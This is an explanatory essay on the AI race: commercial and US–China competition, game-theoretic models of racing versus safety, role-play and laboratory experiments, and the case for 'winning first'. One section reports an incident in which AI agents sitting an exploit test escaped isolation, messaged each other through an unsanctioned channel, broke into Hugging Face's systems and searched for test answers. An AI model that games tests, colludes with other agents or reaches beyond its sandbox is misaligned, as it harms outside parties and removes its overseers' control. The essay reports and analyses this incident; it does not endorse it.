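# The AI race and whether guardrails can hold inside it

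## What the AI race is and who is in it

Artificial intelligence companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, to build the most capable AI systems. Journalists, executives and officials call this the AI race. In a race, unlike in ordinary competition, each side values being ahead for its own sake, which gives it a reason to put speed before care. A developer that spends three months testing a new system gives its rivals that time to advance their own. This pressure has led to a dispute over guardrails, the rules and practices that limit how developers build or release AI, and over whether they can survive such a contest.

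Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In the United States they include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, and Meta. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best-known Chinese developers. The race also involves the investors who pay for the computing, the chip designer Nvidia, and the US and Chinese governments.

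### Three contests under one name

Companies compete for customers, capital and talent, and OpenAI's position in December 2025 shows how closely the three are connected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just declared a "code red" in a memo to staff because of Google's progress. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion while it burned through cash, according to Fortune (2025). It needed subscription revenue to keep growing to satisfy investors. Dozens of its top researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, the start-up of its former technology chief. Altman promised staff a new model within a week. No company's lead in this contest is permanent, as Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

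States compete for economic and military advantage. The Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025 starts from the premise that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits (reproduced and annotated by researchers at the think tank CNAS in *Noteworthy*, 2025). A large ecosystem requires more than the best model, so the strategy also aims to get American systems, chips and standards into use throughout the world, on the reasoning that economic growth comes from the uses of a technology. States therefore also compete over whose technology other countries adopt. Robert Trager, who codirects the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, that he expected Washington to ask those countries to choose between an American and a Chinese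 AI ecosystem.

Some people think the AI race is a race in the strict sense, with a finishing line. They expect a company or a state to reach a capability so powerful that its rivals can never catch up. They usually imagine this happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. If that happens, the front-runner's lead (the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability) might grow by itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI had become better at building its successors.

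That is one executive's judgment, and even if it is right, all the frontier developers could speed up together, with none pulling away. In January 2025, while explaining a fall in technology shares, Trager raised the possibility that a "fast follower" might capture many of the gains, in which case the vastly larger spending needed at the frontier wouldn't be worth it. He added that nobody really knew. Whether one developer can pull away matters because a month's delay in a commercial contest means losing some customers, while in a contest for a decisive capability it could mean losing everything. People who believe they are in the second kind of contest will accept far more risk to avoid the delay.

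The rivalries between companies and between states also reinforce each other. People in the industry bring up China when they argue about regulation. In January 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's "AI czar", claimed that a Chinese company's success proved Trump right to rescind President Biden's AI safety rules. He argued that the rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. When the administration released its strategy that July, the American Innovators Network, which represents smaller technology companies, praised it as bold action against China's growing influence. The White House published this praise in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a page of endorsements it selected, so it shows how the argument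 is made but not how many companies believe it.

Governments rely on companies for national strength. Private investors were to fund Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme that Trump announced in January 2025, and China's national plan leaves the choice of technical direction largely to companies. So a government can see a rule that slows one of its companies as a national loss, and the company has an incentive to encourage that view. In September 2026 Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) observed in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this undercuts the industry's usual argument that it cannot escape the race.

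### How the framing took hold

People described AI as a race between nations before ChatGPT existed. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan opens with the aim of building China's "first-mover advantage" and later describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". China was to keep step with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

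DigiChina's translators described the State Council's AI plan as aspirational, and the Council itself listed what China still lacked, including core algorithms and high-end chips. China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) noted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

Washington applied pressure on high-end chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, dropped an older doctrine that the United States only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He was talking about chips, not AI models, but developers train their models on such chips.

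Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department introduced new export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) that restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that officials explained the rules with Sullivan's phrase. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), an assistant secretary gave another reason for the controls. China aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, a goal set out in a Chinese planning document.

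OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and the commercial contest took its present form. Until then, according to Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023), Google's internal work on generative AI, which produces text or images, had matched or exceeded OpenAI's, but Google had been more cautious about public release because it worried about harms. By February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, while Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built its technology into Microsoft products. Google maintained that it was still testing its systems internally for safety, but people who think competition makes companies less cautious can cite those few months as evidence.

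In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones at what looked like a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% on 27 January, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries". DeepSeek's figure for its training costs, under $6 million, left out earlier research and experiments, so part of the shock came from a bad comparison. The release still mattered politically, because officials could now point to a Chinese competitor that people had heard of.

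Six months later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published a national strategy titled *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (recorded in *White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy*, by the law firm White & Case). The White House's online summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with America "in a race to achieve global dominance" and lists the removal of "onerous regulation" first among its measures.

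The same list includes research on controlling AI systems and a better supply of tests to evaluate them. China's 2017 plan likewise called for AI laws and for the capacity to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025. Both governments wrote some guardrails into their plans for getting ahead, but it is harder to tell from the plans how much speed they would give up for them.

### Four kinds of guardrail

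The most common guardrail is testing before release. A developer gives a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability and uses the results to choose safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need before deployment.

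A developer can also withhold a model, or release it in stages, first to a few users and later to everyone. Before ChatGPT, for example, Google had the technology but withheld it from the public.

Waiting periods and training pauses gain time more directly. A waiting period is a set interval before a developer may release a model or take some other step, while a pause stops or postpones training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, while it dealt with a security breach that its own models had caused.

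The remaining kind of guardrail, shared norms, needs at least two parties. Around the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents relevant to national security.

The burden of these measures varies a good deal, as does who bears it. A company can test, withhold or pause on its own, but then it alone bears the safety tax, which is the time, money or capability that a developer gives up by taking a precaution. Telling a rival government about an accident barely slows development, which may be partly why Washington could propose it to Beijing while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

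### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Amodei says that in the summer of 2026 AI systems began to speed up the development of their own successors, which leaves less time for precautions to catch up. That July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was an actual case of losing control over AI, which had previously only been forecast.

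The agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were taking the ExploitGym test under lighter safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. They were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave one another messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems for the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and made this public the next day.

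OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. How the incident relates to the race is less clear. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to cheating on tests, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over one another's goals, and did not list deadlines among the causes. But the company had also missed several earlier signs of trouble, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, and the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. Haste could have caused that lapse, but so could ordinary confusion in a large organisation.

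### Where people disagree

Nearly everyone in the debate is responding to the argument that competitors cut back on safety because those that don't will fall behind. They have taken four positions on it.

The Trump administration comes closest to the view that the United States should win first and not let guardrails slow its companies. Amodei wants developers, and then governments, to slow down together while the democracies stay ahead. He calls this pacing, meaning that development continues but capability grows slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Others want governments to end the race through a ban or a treaty, because they do not think anyone's lead would make the outcome safe. Still others think people overstate the race between the United States and China, which would make the fear of losing it a poor reason to drop precautions.

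Much of the quarrel comes down to five questions:

- How large is the American lead, and how much delay would it pay for?
- Have companies kept their safety promises when rivals pressed them?
- May competitors lawfully agree to slow down, and can the law bind all of them?
- What have the United States and China actually agreed on AI?
- Could anyone verify a limit on AI development, and enforce it?

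## Why competitors cut back on safety: the argument and its models

Competition can lead a company to cut back on safety even if it is neither greedy nor careless. Suppose three developers each plan to test their next system for six months, and then one cuts its testing to three months. That puts it ahead, which gives the other two a reason to shorten their own testing. If they do, all three end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but with more dangerous systems.

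Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while working at OpenAI. They believed many AI companies would prefer to take less risk than competition pushes them to take. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all of them held back, but each expects to do better by pressing on. For the sake of argument, they mostly treated companies as caring only about profit, though they did not believe this and warned that treating companies this way can help make it true.

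The safety tax is what a company saves by cutting back on safety. It includes spending on staff, testing and research. It also includes lost performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars limits their speed, and lost revenue from products the company decides not to build. In a race, lost time matters most, because a leading company that is delayed for longer than its lead falls behind.

Companies recover some of what they spend on safety, because customers pay more for products they trust, and courts and regulators punish companies whose products hurt people. Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market early, yet they don't keep cutting back on safety to get there first. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of a failure. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers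 can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, the harm often falls on people who never bought it, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

### A model of the race

Six years earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had put the argument into mathematics. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster.

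A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the follower has two options:

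- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so it can expect s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. Its own AI then works with a probability of nearly s − D, and it values that success at 1, so it can expect nearly s − D.

The follower stays behind only if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. So the leader can keep its lead with a safety level of at most D/e, and with full safety if D/e is 1 or more.

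Capability and safety share a scale here, so a lead of 0.2 is one that a rival could make up by giving up a fifth of the full range of precautions. With that lead, the result depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity (e) | Highest safety the leader can afford (0.2/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

If the leader in the middle row chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the follower could expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting it win but nearly 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader therefore stops at 0.4. The follower never actually overtakes in any of the three rows, but the threat of being overtaken limits how careful the leader can be while still winning.

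Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when more teams join and when teams know less about one another. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
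| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is known, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two, so the winner has less room to slow down for safety. An exception arises when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. In a recent model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

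More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, while a leader that sees a rival just behind it knows that too much caution could lose it the race.

This only weakly supports secrecy as a policy, though. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. In the model, openness can also calm a race, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less. Public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when a small lead makes victory very likely.

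### Two games and the trust they require

Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can't make agreements. Whether real rivals could agree on restraint depends partly on which of two games they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. A small change in the payoffs can turn one game into the other. Here is an assurance game, with the payoffs to one of two identical companies:

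| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, its own restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two thirds.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p. Restraint would then be the better choice only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and the company will race even if it trusts its rival completely.

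Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation easier, each corresponding to a number in this example. They are greater trust (p), a larger gain from mutual restraint (the 4), a smaller loss for a company that holds back alone (the 0), a smaller reward for racing alone (the 3), and a worse outcome when everyone races (the 2). In the assurance game, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the trust needed for restraint from two thirds to one half. Companies in an assurance game may only need to show each other that they are keeping their word, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining a company that skips its tests.

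Researchers disagree about which game best describes the competition among AI developers and governments. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. A country that pauses alone loses ground, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so this conclusion largely follows from how the payoff is defined.

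*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma reading. It argues that racing increases several kinds of risk, that the rewards may be smaller than people think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the payoff for racing alone is closer to 3 or 5. People who expect the winner to dominate everyone else permanently will set it high, while those who expect an uncontrolled system to ruin the winner too will set it low. Part of the case for a ban depends on the payoff being low.

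The same companies could also face different games over different guardrails. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This division seems plausible to me only if companies give up little by adopting the practices. A company gains little from being the only one that hides its accidents, but it may gain a lot if it keeps training while the others stop.

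Repetition also helps, because rivals who expect to meet again can reward restraint and punish cheating. Askell and colleagues noted that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Repetition works less well if a company can win the race for good, because one that expects to do so in the next round has no later punishment to fear.

### Races that unfold over time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other do it. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay within what safety research can handle. Once either goes beyond that, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

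Holding back slows the firms' growth, so it benefits them only if the risk is large enough. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both go at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Keeping to the pace of safety research then lowers their annual growth by about 5 percentage points. If the two firms are level and just at the safety limit, both gain from holding back when racing carries an effective risk of disaster above about 5% a year.

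Two firms may both gain from pacing and still fail to do it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms race when risk is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, much as in an assurance game. At high risk, always racing is no longer stable, but pacing still is. These firms care only about their own profits, so restraint would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

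Openness makes cheating less attractive in this model, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can use what they learn only to decide how much to cut back on safety, whereas these firms can also use it to respond to a rival that cheats.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is. One possible explanation is that each player believes the other will deploy anyway. Each then sees disaster as about equally likely whatever it does, so it considers only the prize when deciding whether to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses makes both firms safer, at least until its rival overtakes it.

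*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft labelled preliminary, found that better safety technology can make the problem worse. In its model, two states compete to be the first to deploy a powerful technology, and they learn more about it over time. At any point a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states.

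In one example, enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most capable version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait until it catches up. Above about 20%, the leader can wait too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but the whole race more dangerous, because both states would stop waiting.

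This is risk compensation, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the claim to cases in which competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. Bitter enemies may deploy them anyway, in which case safer technology reduces the danger. A large enough safety improvement helps in every case. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety research favours pacing, but in their model it raises the capability that firms can reach without risk. Stafford and colleagues studied improvements that make a still-dangerous deployment somewhat less dangerous.

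Stafford and colleagues also found that a bigger lead does not always make a race safer. A state that is far behind gives up, and two states that are level may both be careful. The danger comes from a state that is behind and hates to lose, but could still win by cutting back on safety. Its recklessness can also push the leader to deploy early, to end the race before the other side causes a disaster.

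### Games and experiments with people

Because models show only what follows from their assumptions, researchers have also tried to observe how people behave. The longest-running attempt is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and drew on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

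Players form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Every turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes with dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

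When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. Players in company roles told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to accept. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and even then defections were common. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

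The game gave players reasons to behave this way even though they knew about AI risk. It has victory conditions and it ends, so a player on the last turn has little to lose by gambling, while a real company would have to live with the result. The three facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the study from their own recollections, with written records for only 17 of the games. The findings are better evidence that intelligent people can talk themselves into racing than of how often real leaders would do it.

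Laboratory experiments are less realistic than actual AI development, but they let researchers control the conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people up and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

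The data did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. When the researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, the clearest was that people copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round were nearly twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice, other things being equal.

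The finding in the study's title is less certain. Among pairs who had both just played safe, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this link was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again on new players. The copying result does at least fit the assurance game, in which each side's restraint depends on what it expects of the other.

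Other researchers have put language models into the same race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier models followed extreme policies, while people's choices varied more, so the models are poor substitutes for human players. Models also differ from one another. In a *GT-HarmBench* scenario about autonomous weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

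### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that one team wins everything, but in Intelligence Rising, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but never finish. They added that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, because latecomers can learn from the pioneers' research and see how the market develops. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to skimp on safety.

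*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) replaces the single prize with a market that teams share in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety may lose its whole share if customers find out. Suppose two careful teams each have half the market, and one becomes 1.5 times as fast by dropping its precautions. Its share rises to 60%. But if customers have more than a one-in-six chance of finding out, its expected share is less than the half it started with, though this leaves out what it saves on precautions. So the pressure to race depends a good deal on whether outsiders can see what a company is doing.

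The second assumption is that a given amount of safety always slows progress by the same amount. In practice, the slowdown can change. A test that every developer must run doesn't make any of them fall behind the others, and researchers can find more efficient ways to run it. Skipping a precaution can also slow a developer down, as it did when OpenAI's lightly safeguarded test led to the Hugging Face breach and delayed the company's training. The argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* depends on safety work slowing capability progress. That is probably true of some precautions, such as a long pause, but not of others.

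The third assumption is that a disaster harms all competitors equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, whoever caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead puts the risk only on the team that ignores precautions, as Fernández Domingos and Han did in their experiment. This doesn't remove the race, though one would expect it to make teams more careful. When Stafford and colleagues made the harm fall mainly on the state that caused it, their main results still held, because each state still wanted to avoid losing. The states lost only their motive to deploy early to prevent the other side's accident.

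A disaster could also harm mainly the public and leave the developers in business. The developers would then have less reason to be careful than any team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, unless courts or regulators made them pay for the harm.

Rivals may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and Askell and colleagues thought this could make cooperation much harder. Suppose a cautious company values racing alone at 3, as in the assurance game, while its less worried rival values it at 5. The rival will race whatever the cautious company promises. If the cautious company knows this, it will race too, because it would get 2 from racing and 0 from restraining alone.

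## The case for winning first

A country that holds back while its rival races may end up behind and no safer. The Trump administration and its allies build their case on this risk, and they believe a guardrail that slows the leader is itself dangerous because it could put a worse government in the lead. Vice President JD Vance made an early version of this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, when he told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The White House took the same position in its AI Action Plan that July.

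Supporters of winning first tend to treat four arguments as one: China would gain whatever America gave up, leading is the best defence, regulation protects big companies, and delay means lost lives and money. These arguments rest on different facts, and a person can accept one without the others.

### China gains what America gives up

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. Two weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", and indicated that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

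Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. The country with the most capable AI will have an advantage over the others that nothing else can offset.
2. China will not slow down just because the United States does.
3. If the United States slows down, then, its lead will shrink and China may overtake it.
4. Chinese leadership in AI would be worse than the dangers that slowing down would reduce.
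5. The United States should therefore not slow down.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who still advised him on technology, told CBS News in September that if America paused all development, the Chinese "will race ahead" (Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). He had some evidence that they were close. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a public ranking of coding models and beat frontier American systems on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). American companies don't wait for one another either. When Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

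Amodei accepts part of this argument. In the essay announcing the delay, he wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

The best reply is that a leader who loses control of a system has not won. A system that escapes its American developer can harm Americans wherever China stands in the race. OpenAI was among the leaders when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sacks told CBS that companies shouldn't build what they can't control. That rule is sensible, but it implies that companies shouldn't build some systems even to stay ahead of China.

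The argument also justifies less than its supporters want. Bessent's view that nothing else would matter corresponds to an enmity near 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but even at that level the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Fear of China is therefore a reason to avoid any delay longer than the lead, but a much weaker reason to avoid shorter ones.

Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. One wait would fit inside that lead. Supporters of winning first could answer that the waits add up, since three consecutive 90-day waits would total about nine months. The time lost would probably be less, because other research would continue during each wait. Trump's claim that America leads by a lot doesn't help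 his side, since a large lead leaves more room for delay, and Sacks's worry about Kimi K3 supports the argument better.

### Leading as a defence

Bessent made a more modest argument on CNBC on 20 November 2026. He said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The argument assumes only that hostile groups will get powerful models whatever America does, and that defenders who have better models first can repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. If both are true, slowing American labs leaves defenders with less time, whether or not anyone can win the race for good.

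By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed major flaws in software, and banks were hurrying to fix them. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks and planned to help smaller ones next, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. If a hostile group had gotten such a model first, it could have found the same flaws before the banks knew about them.

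But officials also feared that criminals or terrorists would exploit Mythos itself. The same model can help a bank or a thief find flaws, and American advances spread abroad. In September US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models. Bessent called this distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Where distillation works, a more capable American model also helps improve the models Bessent wants to defend against.

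A lead therefore protects people only if defenders get access first and use the time. A bank that needs a year to repair its software gets little from a six-month lead. Developers would also have to keep their models secure and release them in stages, starting with defenders. Both measures are guardrails. Bessent's argument is a reason to avoid a long halt to American development, but not a reason to skip testing or release a model to everyone at once.

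### Who would write the rules

Vance also warned in Paris that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked proposals to test models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American licensing offices known for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line, that China would win and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). Bessent told a House committee in September that capture by the large labs "will stop innovation", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

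Their reasoning has these steps:

1. Tests, audits and reports have fixed costs, which a small company must pay as well as a large one.
2. Large companies can pay more easily, and they have the lawyers and contacts to influence what the rules require.
3. Strict rules therefore keep out new competitors.
4. With fewer competitors, American companies innovate less.
5. Strict rules would therefore weaken the United States in the race.

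If the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 1% of a $2 billion budget but 40% of a start-up's $50 million budget.

The administration's alternative is more open models. Bessent told Congress that developing them in America was key to competing with China (Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026)). In July Sacks opposed even labelling Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) as tainted by theft, because American companies build on them. He said Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor had started from an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2.5 (ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). Support for open models is hard to reconcile with the argument about defence, because no developer can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be useful to attackers.

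Lawmakers could answer the point about costs by limiting the obligations to the largest developers. The start-up with $50 million would then pay nothing, and a company rich enough to train a frontier model could presumably afford to test it. Anthropic's own framework places the obligations on the developers of the most capable models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. The framework would let the government block dangerous models, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

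Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, thinks this makes regulatory capture worse. He argues that if the rules cover only companies with large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Even with an exemption for small companies, somebody has to decide what counts as a safe model, and much of the expertise is inside the companies that the law would cover.

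Still, we can't judge whether a rule works by a company's motives. A test that catches a dangerous model is useful even if the company that lobbied for it hoped to hurt its rivals. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. A company looking mainly for legal protection would ask for compliance to shield it from that liability.

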